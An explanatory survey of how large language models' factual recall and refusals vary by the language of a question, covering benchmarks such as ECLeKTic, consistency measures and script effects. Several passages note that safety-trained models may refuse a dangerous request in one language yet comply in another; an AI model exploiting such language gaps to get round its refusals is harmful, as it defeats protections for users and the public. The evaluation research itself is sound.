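# Cross-lingual gaps in factual knowledge and refusal in large language models

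## What does it mean for a model to know a fact in one language and not in another?

A large language model learns from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. Its answer to a factual question can depend on the language in which the question is asked. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked a set of models which country the artist Rashed Al Shashai comes from. Several correctly answered Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but failed when asked in English, Hindi and Swahili.

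A person who speaks Arabic and English and knows where Al Shashai comes from can say so in either language. Models apparently cannot always do this, and in this case they failed even in English, the language that dominates their training. Similarly, a model may decline a dangerous request in one language and comply with it in another. Both gaps matter for finding out what a model knows, because most knowledge tests use a single language, usually English.

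### Where a model's facts come from

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text in an enormous collection. Developers don't enter facts directly. If many pages mention that Al Shashai comes from Saudi Arabia, weights that carry the association predict those pages better. Parametric knowledge means the facts that a model can give from its trained weights, without search or documents. Researchers test for it with closed-book questions, such as the one about Al Shashai, which the model must answer without outside sources.

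The text is spread very unevenly across languages. In the July 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages, Turkish of 1.35%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65% (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*).

Training sets contain a larger share of English than the web does. Developers seldom publish the mix of languages, so Takase and Honda (2026) estimated it in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They had each model generate 100,000 texts from an empty prompt and counted the languages, assuming that the output mirrors the training text. English made up 92.3% of the output from Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9% from Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% from Alibaba's Qwen 3, compared with 43.0% of their own sample of Common Crawl. Russian made up 9.8% of the Common Crawl sample but only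 0.4% of Llama 3.1's output. The method is indirect, but for Llama 2, whose developers published the shares, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model).

For most languages, there is very little training text, and it comes from a narrow range of sources. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pretraining dataset with 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. A model can learn much of a language's grammar from a Bible translation, but it can't learn facts such as the nationality of a living artist.

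Researchers call languages high-resource or low-resource depending on how much text is available for training, but they draw the line in different places. Aggarwal and colleagues class Arabic as medium-resource and Turkish as low-resource, although Turkish has about twice as many pages in Common Crawl. Mortazavi and colleagues object to the term "low-resource" because it doesn't distinguish a shortage of raw text from a shortage of labelled data. Persian, for example, has billions of words of raw text but lacks labelled data for many tasks.

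For any particular fact, the overall size of a language may matter less than whether people wrote the fact down in it. A fact's source language is the language of most of the training text about it, and a target language is any other language in which someone asks about it. The knowledge gap is the drop in accuracy from source to target. For Al Shashai the source language is presumably Arabic, though nobody has searched the models' training text to check. English can therefore be the language with lower accuracy. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which a model answers a question correctly in its original language but gives a plausible wrong answer to the English translation.

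Differences in script complicate the question further because a model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a name in Arabic letters breaks into entirely different tokens from the same name in Latin letters. Aggarwal and colleagues found that models did better in Swahili and Turkish than the low-resource label would suggest, and they attributed this to the Latin script that both languages share with English. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it separately.

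After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good and bad responses. Part of this is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. The underlying facts may well stay in the weights even when the model refuses.

### Four reasons for a missing answer

When a model fails to answer a question correctly in Swahili, it may never have learned the fact, may have learned it but failed to retrieve it, may have misread the question, or may have declined to answer.

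In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) call facts a model hasn't learned "empty shelves" and facts it has learned but can't reach "lost keys". They tell the two apart using only the model's answers. For 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave each model the article's text up to the answer and had the model supply the answer. If it could, they took the fact to be in the weights. Then they removed the article and asked for the same fact in four ordinary questions, with two wordings in each direction. For example, they asked where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

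GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two leading models of 2025, held 95–98% of the facts by the article test, but they could not recall 25–33% of the facts unless they were allowed to "think" by writing intermediate text before answering. The standard was strict. To count as knowing a fact, a model had to get all four questions right more than half the time, so these failures include facts that a model could recall in one direction only. Calderon and colleagues varied the wording and direction of their questions but not the language. Changing the language moves a question at least as far from the text in which the fact first appeared, so recall probably fails across languages too.

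There is some direct evidence that a wrong answer does not always mean the model lacks the fact. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. In English, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token, and it raised accuracy in all seven languages of a multilingual test. Part of the gain must come from the hint itself, because the opening letters of "Saudi Arabia" leave few countries to choose from.

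A model can also have a fact but misread the question in one language. When Aggarwal and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B in English where Dijon is, it placed the city in France and gave its region and department. When they asked in Hindi, it misread the name as "De Janeiro", placed it in Brazil, and described Rio.

A model may decline to answer by saying that it is unsure, though *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that the correct answer is often among the top-ranked tokens even then. It may also refuse because of its safety training, which is unlikely for a question about an artist's nationality but could easily happen for one about a dangerous pathogen.

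Plain accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so all four cases count as zero. The grading often hides the difference too. Aggarwal and colleagues used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It had three ratings for correct answers, sorted by the language of the reply, and one for everything else. A wrong country, the confusion over Dijon and a refusal would all get that last rating.

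Calderon and colleagues had their judge label unattempted answers separately, and excluded them from the score. A question's grade is *c* / (*c* + *i*), where *c* is the number of correct responses and *i* the number of incorrect ones. The drawback is that a model that answers correctly once, answers incorrectly once and refuses six times gets a grade of one half, while its plain accuracy would be one eighth. Excluding these answers made little difference in their data, where less than 5% of answers were unclear or unattempted, but it would make a large difference on questions that provoke refusals.

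A model's answer also depends on chance. Models usually choose among likely next tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Response variance is how much those answers vary. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that ambiguous wording and faulty answer extraction can also make the result on a single item unreliable, and concludes that one failure is not enough for a diagnosis.

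### Why a right answer proves more than a wrong one

The default score is the accuracy an evaluator gets by asking each question once, plainly, in one language. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do, such as by asking several times, allowing it to think, or training it further. An evaluator can also use a pivot language, for example by telling the model to work in English before it answers in Swahili. Latent knowledge is whatever the model holds but does not show when asked in the default way. If the Arabic answer about Al Shashai is genuine, his nationality is latent knowledge in an English test.

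*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't state how the capability was elicited. The language of the questions is part of that configuration.

In a closed-book test, a right answer that is too specific to guess must have come from the weights, but a wrong answer fits any of the four explanations. In *Inside-Out*, for example, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who relied on the output alone would have reported that the model lacked these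 facts.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. But a model that misses a fact in every wording, in several languages, and even with room to reason before answering probably does not know it.

A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) separate three ways in which a model trained on English and then on Persian can be right in Persian. It may carry the fact over from English, it may have learned the fact directly from the Persian text, or it may guess without knowing the fact, using a shallow cue such as a Persian name that hints at an Iranian city. To make guessing harder, they chose wrong answers similar to the correct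 one, such as other large Iranian cities.

The Al Shashai example is open to this doubt because Saudi Arabia is the only Arabic-speaking country among the thirteen in the study, which makes it an obvious guess for an Arabic name in an Arabic question. One right answer there does not rule out guessing, and repeated success on facts that are hard to guess would be much stronger evidence of knowledge.

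### Accuracy and consistency

Cross-lingual consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to a question in two languages, whether or not the answer is correct. Accuracy is how often its answers are correct. The table shows how four imaginary models might answer the question about Al Shashai, with their answers translated into English.

| Model | Asked in Arabic | Asked in English | Asked in Swahili | Correct answers | Language pairs that agree |
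|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | Saudi Arabia | Egypt | Egypt | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| C | Saudi Arabia | Egypt | Jordan | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| D | Egypt | Egypt | Egypt | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Model D is perfectly consistent and always wrong. Models B and C have the same accuracy, but B repeats the same wrong answer across languages, while C's wrong answers vary. Consistency is also practical to measure because it doesn't require an answer key. If a question has only one correct answer and a model gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong.

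The "knowledge transferability" score of Aggarwal and colleagues depends only on the difference between two error rates, one for questions in the language of the country associated with the fact and one for questions in other languages. A model with equal error rates gets a perfect score, even if both rates are high or the model misses entirely different facts in each case.

### Two gaps in one test

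The refusal gap is the difference between languages in how often a model declines the same harmful request, while the knowledge gap is the difference in how well it recalls facts. A model could have either gap without the other. Both can affect scores on a test of hazardous knowledge, such as questions about pathogens, though not necessarily in the same direction. In 2023, researchers found that early safety-trained models refused less often in low-resource languages, where knowledge tends to be weaker.

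When refusals count as wrong answers, a model can seem to know more in the language where it knows less. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80 of 100 questions on a dangerous subject in English and 50 in Swahili, but it refuses 60% of the questions in English and 10% in Swahili, regardless of whether it knows the answer. It would then get 32 right in English and 45 in Swahili.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that evaluators seeking an upper bound on risk use models whose safety measures do not suppress their capabilities. One option is a helpful-only model, which has had no refusal training. In the made-up case, the helpful-only version would score 80 in English and 50 in Swahili, and the 30-point difference would come from the knowledge gap alone.

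## How large are the knowledge gaps between languages, and how are they measured?

Measured knowledge gaps in real models range from about 1 point to about 36, compared with 30 for the imaginary model above. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests rather than between the models. Aggarwal and colleagues found the largest gaps, in a study of open models up to early 2025. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of about 6 to 10 points for several strong recent models on facts recorded mainly in one language. The smallest gap in that paper, 0.8 points, was for a small model that answered only about 5% of the questions correctly even in the source language, so its score had little room to fall in other languages.

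A gap in percentage points means little without the accuracy scores it was calculated from. Its size also depends on which facts the researchers chose, how they translated the questions and how they graded the answers.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

*X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) tested models in 23 languages with incomplete sentences such as "Punta Cana is located in _", using facts from Wikidata, a public database that names people, places and things in many languages. Models of the time, such as multilingual BERT, could fill blanks in sentences but could not hold a conversation. They got less than 15% right in high-resource languages such as English and Spanish, and less than 5% in some low-resource ones, such as Marathi and Yoruba. Almost half of the facts that the models recalled were recalled in only one language.

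Grading can make knowledge gaps between languages look larger than they are. Jiang and colleagues accepted any name that Wikidata lists for an answer, so "America" and "the US" both counted. But in languages such as Russian, where a name's ending depends on its role in the sentence, they also required the correct ending. A model that gave the right city with the wrong ending would be marked wrong, a mistake that is rarely possible in English. If Wikidata listed fewer names in Marathi than in English, a model would also appear to know less in Marathi than it does.

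Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, extended the approach to 53 languages and made the task easier by having multilingual BERT rank candidates of the right type, such as cities, instead of producing the answer freely. They could translate only 43% of the facts on average, so they divided the model's score in each language by its English score on the same facts. This ratio was below 60% in 32 languages, and the lowest was around 20%.

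Translation errors lowered accuracy slightly, but far too little to explain the differences between languages. Google Translate had produced the sentence templates, so Kassner and colleagues had native speakers correct them in three languages and reran the harder, free-answer version of the test. Accuracy rose from 18.1% to 19.4% in German and from 5.4% to 6.2% in Hindi, and stayed at 0.4% in Japanese.

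They also found that the language of the question biases the model's answer towards countries where people speak that language. For the template "X was created in _", the model's most frequent answer was Japan in English, Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch, although the underlying facts were the same. Taking the most common answer across languages raised accuracy from 35.0% (English alone) to 41.1%, presumably in part because these biases cancelled out. This bias can produce a measured gap between languages even when the model's knowledge doesn't differ between them.

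### Measuring agreement instead of accuracy

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, set accuracy aside and measured cross-lingual consistency. Their measure, RankC, compares how a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages. For a question with *n* candidates, let P@*j* be the share of the top *j* candidates in one language that are also among the top *j* in the other. The consistency of the question is a weighted sum:

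consistency = *w*₁ × P@1 + *w*₂ × P@2 + … + *w*ₙ × P@*n*

The weight *w*ⱼ is e^(*n*−*j*), divided by the sum of all such terms so that the weights add up to 1. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so the top of the ranking largely determines the score. RankC for a pair of languages is the average score over all questions.

Suppose a model ranks three candidate countries for the artist Al Shashai. In Arabic, its order is Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Jordan, and in English it is Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Jordan. The top choices differ, so P@1 is 0. The top two are the same pair in a different order, so P@2 is 1, and P@3 is 1 because it covers the whole list. Weighting these values by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a consistency of 0.33. If the model had put Saudi Arabia first in both languages and swapped the other two, it would have scored 0.88.

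Qi and colleagues applied this measure to 6,792 questions that exist in all 17 of their languages. Average consistency was low in every model and lowest, at 25%, in BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters. Two random orderings of ten candidates, about the average number in the test, would score 16%. From the smallest to the largest of four BLOOM models, accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, but consistency rose by only about 2 percentage points. These models are very small by current standards, and Qi and colleagues warn against generalising from them. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

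Consistency counts matching wrong answers as much as matching right ones, but it still tends to rise with accuracy. A model that gets 90% of questions right in each of two languages must give the same right answer in both for at least 80% of them. At 50% accuracy in each, the right answers need not overlap at all. A model can therefore become more consistent by learning more facts in each language separately, without getting better at transferring knowledge between them.

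### Facts from a single Wikipedia

All three tests translate the same set of facts into every language and check whether the model gets them right, but a correct answer doesn't show that knowledge transferred between languages. A model that names Beijing as the capital of China in Hungarian may have learned it from Hungarian text, and a developer could improve the score just by adding more of that text.

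*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Google, uses facts that a model has probably seen in only one language. They come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of the 12 languages it covers. For example, the German Wikipedia has an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. If a model can name him when asked in Korean, it has probably carried the fact over from German.

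The questions come from a sample of 100 such articles per language from July 2023, each with at least 100 views that year. Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators removed general-knowledge questions and made the rest clear to outsiders, for example by changing "Survivor" to the Israeli version of "Survivor". Each question was then machine-translated into the other 11 languages, and other annotators checked the translations. This left 384 questions and 4,224 translations. The source languages are unevenly represented, with 64 questions from Hindi and 16 from German.

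The design depends on Wikipedia's coverage in each language reflecting that of the rest of the web. If there are Korean fan pages about Tobias Meister, a model may have learned the fact directly in Korean, and the test would overstate transfer. Nobody outside the laboratories can check this against the training text. Goldman and colleagues tested whether the results were specific to obscure topics by building a second set of 964 questions from heavily viewed articles that were missing from at least one of the Wikipedias. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8% on this set and 65.0% on the original.

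They define two scores. Overall success is the share of all items that a model answers correctly both in the target language and in the source language. The transfer score has the same numerator, but its denominator includes only items whose question the model answered correctly in the source language. It follows that

overall success = source-language accuracy × transfer score

so dividing one published figure by the other recovers how much the model knew to begin with. The table does this for five of the eight models in the paper and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose results appeared soon afterwards in a blog post, Goldman and Shaham's *ECLeKTic* (2025).

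| Model | Overall success | Transfer score | Implied source-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 77.0% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% | 22% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9% |

Of every 100 questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro answered about 64 correctly in the source language. On average, it answered 42 of those correctly in another language too and missed 22. It got the other 36 wrong even in the source language, so most of its failures on this test were not due to a language gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 68 correctly in the source language and 32 incorrectly. Of the 68, it answered 53 correctly in another language and missed 16 (numbers are rounded). If source-language accuracy had stayed at 64%, the better transfer score alone would have raised overall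 success to 49%, so about 8 of the 11 points of improvement came from transfer. GPT-4o had a slightly higher transfer score than Gemini 2.0 Pro, and its overall success was lower only because it knew fewer of the facts in the source language.

The published averages may be slightly too high. The paper's 4,608 evaluated items include the 384 questions in their source language, which pass the transfer test automatically. If the averages count them, Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer to the other 11 languages was about 62% instead of 65%.

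Transfer also varied widely between languages. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese and 100% from German to Indonesian, though the second figure is uncertain because there were only 16 German questions. Transfer was generally easier between languages with the same script. It also depended on direction. Facts from Hindi carried over to other languages 78.6% of the time, while facts from other languages carried over to Hindi only 59.6% of the time.

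A model could fail here because a translated question is confusing. To test for this, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question in the target language along with the relevant text from the original article, still in the source language. Overall success rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. The model could evidently read the translated questions and express the answers, so translation and grading errors together can account for only a few percentage points of the failure rate. The model failed mostly because it could not access the fact without the text.

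### How much of the transfer score is transfer?

The transfer score has its own problem, which comes from chance. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time in every language, so there is no gap between languages. If we take the questions it got right in German and ask them once in Korean, it will get about half of them right, giving a transfer score of about 50%. A model that recalls facts more reliably will get a higher transfer score, even if the language of the question matters just as much.

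Bajpai and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, therefore asked every ECLeKTic question ten times in each language. For each question they compared the share of correct answers in the target languages with the share in the source language, and fitted a straight line through the origin. The slope is their "hardness adjusted transfer" (HAT) score. A slope of 1, reported as 100, means the model answers as reliably in other languages as in the source language. The table gives their results for six models, with source-language accuracy calculated from the other columns.

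| Model | Accuracy in source language | Accuracy in target languages | Knowledge gap (points) | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 60.5% | 8.0 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 45.2% | 10.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 44.1% | 8.7 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9% | 44.5% | 6.4 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 2.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
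| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 19.8% | 6.5 | 58.8 | 63.8 |

Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score rose by 12 points and the HAT score by 3, while the knowledge gap widened slightly. These results are compatible because the newer model gets many more of the facts right, and does so more reliably, but the fraction it still gets right when the language changes has barely moved. Some of the improvement that Google reported between Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro may have the same explanation, although nobody seems to have published HAT scores for those two models.

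The table also shows that Gemini 3 Flash loses less accuracy in other languages than its transfer score of 78% suggests. It was right in the source language 68.5% of the time and in both languages about 53% of the time (78% of 68.5%), yet its accuracy in the target languages was 60.5%. The remaining 7 points must come from questions it got right in a target language but wrong in the source language. Neither of ECLeKTic's own scores counts these answers, but they matter as much as the losses to someone trying to find out everything a model knows. Repeated sampling is the way to tell whether they reflect a real difference between languages or only response variance.

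The HAT score also has limitations. Because the line must pass through the origin, a fact that the model never gets right in the source language has no effect on the slope, even if the model always gets it right in another language. The confidence intervals are wide for the weaker models, about 47 to 66 for Gemma 3 4B and 35 to 61 for Gemma 3 1B. For most purposes I would rather see plain accuracy in both languages, from which a reader can work out the gap.

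These numbers also depend a good deal on two settings unrelated to language, which are whether the model's thinking is switched on and how its answers are scored. With thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 50.9% to 42.7% in the source language and from 44.5% to 29.4% in the others, so the gap roughly doubled from 6.4 to 13.3 points. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports ECLeKTic "transfer scores" between high-resource languages of 46.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45.8% for GPT-5, while Google reports 77.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of languages is unlikely to explain a 30-point difference. The two models score about the same within that study, but its figures aren't comparable with Google's.

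Grading is a further source of error, because a model judge may handle some languages better than others. Bajpai and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges from different companies, since judges tend to favour models from their own family. They then checked the judges on questions whose answer is a year, which a simple program can also grade. The judges and the program agreed on more than 93% of answers in languages such as Hebrew, Hindi and English, but on only 72–83% in East Asian languages. Bajpai and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the program, which had trouble with the way those languages format dates. That may well be right, but recognising a year such as 1269 is much easier than deciding whether two Korean spellings refer to the same Portuguese footballer.

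A judge's own knowledge can also interfere with its grading. Aggarwal and colleagues tried Llama-3-70B as a judge in a test where the correct response followed from a deliberately false premise, that Catherine the Great lives in India. The model still treated Russia as correct, even though it had been given the expected answer.

### Thirteen countries and their languages

Aggarwal and colleagues measure the knowledge gap with questions that ask which country a city, artist, athlete, landmark, festival or politician belongs to. The questions cover 13 countries, each with an associated language, such as Thai for Thailand. They describe the benchmark as 10,000 facts in 13 languages, but it has about 800 distinct questions, each in 13 versions.

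All 14 models, which ranged from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, made significantly more errors outside the associated language. Llama-3-70B did best, with errors on 2.4% of questions in the associated language and 9.9% in the others, a gap of 7.5 points. Gemma-2-2B had error rates of 10.0% and 45.8%, a gap of about 36 points. Smaller models generally had larger gaps, but models of similar size also differed, with Gemma-2-9B doing much better than Mistral-7B.

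Aggarwal and colleagues combine the two error rates into a single score. With *a* for the error rate in the associated language and *b* for the rate in the others, both as fractions, the formulas are:

- factual recall = 3/2 × (1/(*a* + *b* + 1) − 1/3)
- knowledge transferability = 2 × (1/(|*a* − *b*| + 1) − 1/2)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low, so equal but high error rates no longer produce a good score. Llama-3-70B scores 0.848 and Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.336.

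The language bias that Kassner and colleagues found is a serious problem for this design, because the obvious guess in the associated language is always right, as it was for Al Shashai. A model that knew nothing but always guessed the country associated with the question's language, such as "Thailand" for every question in Thai, would score 100% in the associated language and 0% in the others, a knowledge gap of 100 points. Real models do not guess this consistently, but any tendency to do so widens the measured gap. ECLeKTic is less exposed because its answers include names, dates and other details that cannot be guessed from the language of the question.

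One result suggests that weak language skills are not the whole explanation. In the four high-resource languages (English, Chinese, French and Japanese), the average error rate was 3.8% for questions about the associated country and 29.8% for questions about the other countries. That gap of 26 points is about the same as the 24-point gaps in the medium- and low-resource groups. Even in languages they handle well, such as English and French, models did much worse on other countries' cities and politicians, though the bias may again explain part of the difference.

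### Searching for the worst cases

*Cross-Lingual Pitfalls* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports average drops of more than 50 points between English and other languages for most of the ten models, across 16 languages. These drops are far larger than any gap described above, but they measure something different.

The search started with English questions from existing datasets and their translations. A model added a distracting passage about one of the wrong answers to each question, and Google Translate translated the passage into the target language. Several other models then answered both versions. The search kept the pairs with high accuracy in English and low accuracy in the target language, added more distractions to them, and repeated the process. It produced about 6,600 pairs, most of them for less than five cents each.

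Questions entered the dataset only if accuracy was near-perfect in English and much lower in another language. The size of the drop therefore reflects how well the search worked and can't be used to estimate the average gap. The drop also depends heavily on which models the search used to pick the questions. On the English–Chinese pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by nearly 30 points when the search used other models, and by 58 points when GPT-4o was one of the models the search was trying to make fail.

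Xu and colleagues also tested plain translations without the distractions. In the four languages where they report this comparison, none of the plain questions met their standard for a weakness, compared with 2–7% of questions with distractions but no search and 13–59% with the full search. There may still have been a gap on the plain questions, because a question counted only if several models failed it. But the result suggests that many of these failures come from trouble following a cluttered question in Chinese or Japanese, rather than from failing to recall a fact. The method is good at finding weaknesses to fix, and it shows that a model can be much more fragile in one language than its average score suggests.

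### Why exam scores converge first

AI laboratories mostly report multilingual ability as scores on broad exams. According to a Hacker News commenter's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 scored 93.2% on GMMLU (academic exam questions in many languages), 92.9% on MILU (Indian languages) and 90.5% on INCLUDE (questions drawn from local exams). Scores this high leave little room for a large average gap, but a single score for many languages can still hide a language with a much lower one.

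Anthropic has also used ECLeKTic, but without testing transfer between languages. The multilingual factual honesty section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses only the questions in their original language, with German topics in German and Hindi topics in Hindi. It reports the share of correct answers and a net score (correct minus incorrect answers), which penalises guessing. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the best net score of the models tested. This is a reasonable test of whether a model knows local facts and admits when it doesn't, but it can't reveal a knowledge gap between languages because no question appears in a second language.

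Bajpai and colleagues ran the same 20 model configurations on ECLeKTic and on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of 588 multiple-choice exam questions in 29 languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.4 points higher on the exam in other languages than in English, but lost 8.0 points on ECLeKTic. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.8 points on the exam and 10.3 on ECLeKTic. GPT-OSS-120B instead lost more on the exam (6.6 points) than on ECLeKTic (2.4 points), mostly because it answered few ECLeKTic questions correctly even in their source language. As a share of its source-language accuracy, it lost between 8% and 9% on both.

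There are three reasons to expect exam scores to converge across languages first. One exam question asks for the term for an individual with cell lines from two different zygotes (chimaerism). Biology textbooks explain this in many languages, so a model may have learned it separately in each, a flaw that translated tests share. The exam also lists the right answer among ten options, so a model that could not have produced the term may still recognise it or rule out the others. Finally, many exam questions reward reasoning, which a model can apply in any language, but a model cannot work out by reasoning who dubs Brad Pitt in German.

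Changes over time fit this explanation, though the evidence is uncertain. Bajpai and colleagues split the models by whether their training data ended before or after January 2025. The median HAT score rose from 73 to 88 on the exam and from 65 to 75 on ECLeKTic. They describe progress on ECLeKTic as stalled, which seems too strong for a 10-point rise, but the difference disappeared (68.3 against 68.7) when they let the data determine which newer models to group with the older ones. The exam still showed a clear improvement under that grouping. They also note that newer models may have seen the test questions during training, which would make transfer look better than it is.

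Bajpai and colleagues consider the remaining gap on ECLeKTic less important in practice, because a model with a search engine can look these facts up. That is fair for a user who wants a fact such as who dubs Brad Pitt, but search doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know which facts are stored in the model's weights. For that purpose, a multilingual exam score above 90% is weak evidence that the model's performance no longer depends on the language of the question.

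## Where inside a model does a fact get lost between languages?

When Gemini 2.0 Flash had the source text in its prompt, it answered almost every translated ECLeKTic question. Without the text, it had to retrieve the fact from its weights, which takes several steps, and a change of language can disrupt any of them.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama 2, which correctly names Ottawa as the capital of Canada in English but names Toronto in Chinese. To answer correctly in Chinese, the model has to complete four steps.

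| Step | What the model must do | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the name | Put the tokens of 加拿大 together as one name | It answers about something else, as Llama 3 did when it misread the Hindi name for Dijon |
| Mapping the name to a shared concept | Connect 加拿大 with what it learned about Canada in other languages | It guesses as if it had never heard of the country |
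| Retrieving the attribute | Pick out the capital from everything it associates with Canada | It settles on another Canadian city, and "Ottawa" never becomes its leading candidate in any language |
| Expressing the answer | Turn the answer into Chinese | "Ottawa" is the leading candidate partway through, but the Chinese output is "Toronto" |

The first two steps are hard to separate, and most experiments test them together. Researchers often can't tell from the output alone which step failed, since a failure at either the third or the fourth step could produce "Toronto".

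### Recognising the name

In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model connects the names of the same thing in two languages, which they call entity alignment. They gave the model three examples of translated names and asked it to translate a fourth. Separately, they asked it for 2,619 facts in 17 languages. For each pair of languages, they measured consistency as the number of facts the model got right in both languages divided by the number it got right in at least one.

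The study compared name translation and factual consistency between languages in 12 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In each model, the language pairs with better name translation also had higher consistency. Across the 136 pairs, the correlation was above 0.7 for the subject of the question (Canada) and above 0.5 for the answer (Ottawa). This doesn't prove that one causes the other, because a model with little Persian in its training text will probably be bad at both Persian names and facts in Persian.

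When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer of a fact in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time. But being able to translate a name was often not enough. Gemma 3 12B managed at least one of the four translations (subject and answer, each in both directions) in over 99% of cases, and still got only 64% of the facts right in both languages.

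Liu and colleagues also added the English name in brackets after the name in the question, so that a Japanese question about France contained the word "France". Average accuracy rose from 71% to 76% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 73% to 76% in Gemma 3 12B. The largest gain, from 43% to 56%, was in OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mainly on English text. Most of the errors remained, but since the English name doesn't contain the answer, most of the extra correct answers probably came from facts the models already held.

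### The script barrier

Two spellings of a name in different scripts usually share no tokens, which should make the connection between them harder to learn. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) estimated this effect in five open reasoning models with about 30 to 235 billion parameters. They used ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, which contains questions about local topics in 31 languages.

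They fitted a regression to predict whether each answer was correct, based on the model, the source language, how well the model read the question's language, and whether the source and question languages were the same, belonged to the same family, or shared a script. A shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Once the regression included script, neither a shared family nor asking in the source language made a significant difference. By this estimate, a model that read Indonesian as well as Spanish would recall a fact from Spanish text about as easily in either language.

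The raw difference was smaller. In the three models for which Bandarkar and colleagues give separate scores, ECLeKTic accuracy was 6 to 7 points lower when the scripts differed. They acknowledge that translated questions may be more ambiguous across scripts, since rare names often have no agreed spelling in another alphabet.

The researchers therefore also ran an experiment. These models nearly always reason in English before answering, whatever the language of the question. The researchers made the reasoning begin with a sentence giving the key name in its original spelling, and compared this with the same opening without the name. Including the name raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points across three models when the scripts differed, and by 0.5 points when they matched.

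If writing the name in its original script turns a wrong answer into a right one that is too specific to guess, the fact was latent knowledge that the model could reach from one spelling but not the other. Some of the gain may have a simpler explanation, though. A name in Hebrew letters suggests that the question is about Israel, which narrows the plausible answers. It can also clear up an ambiguous spelling that would have confused a human reader too.

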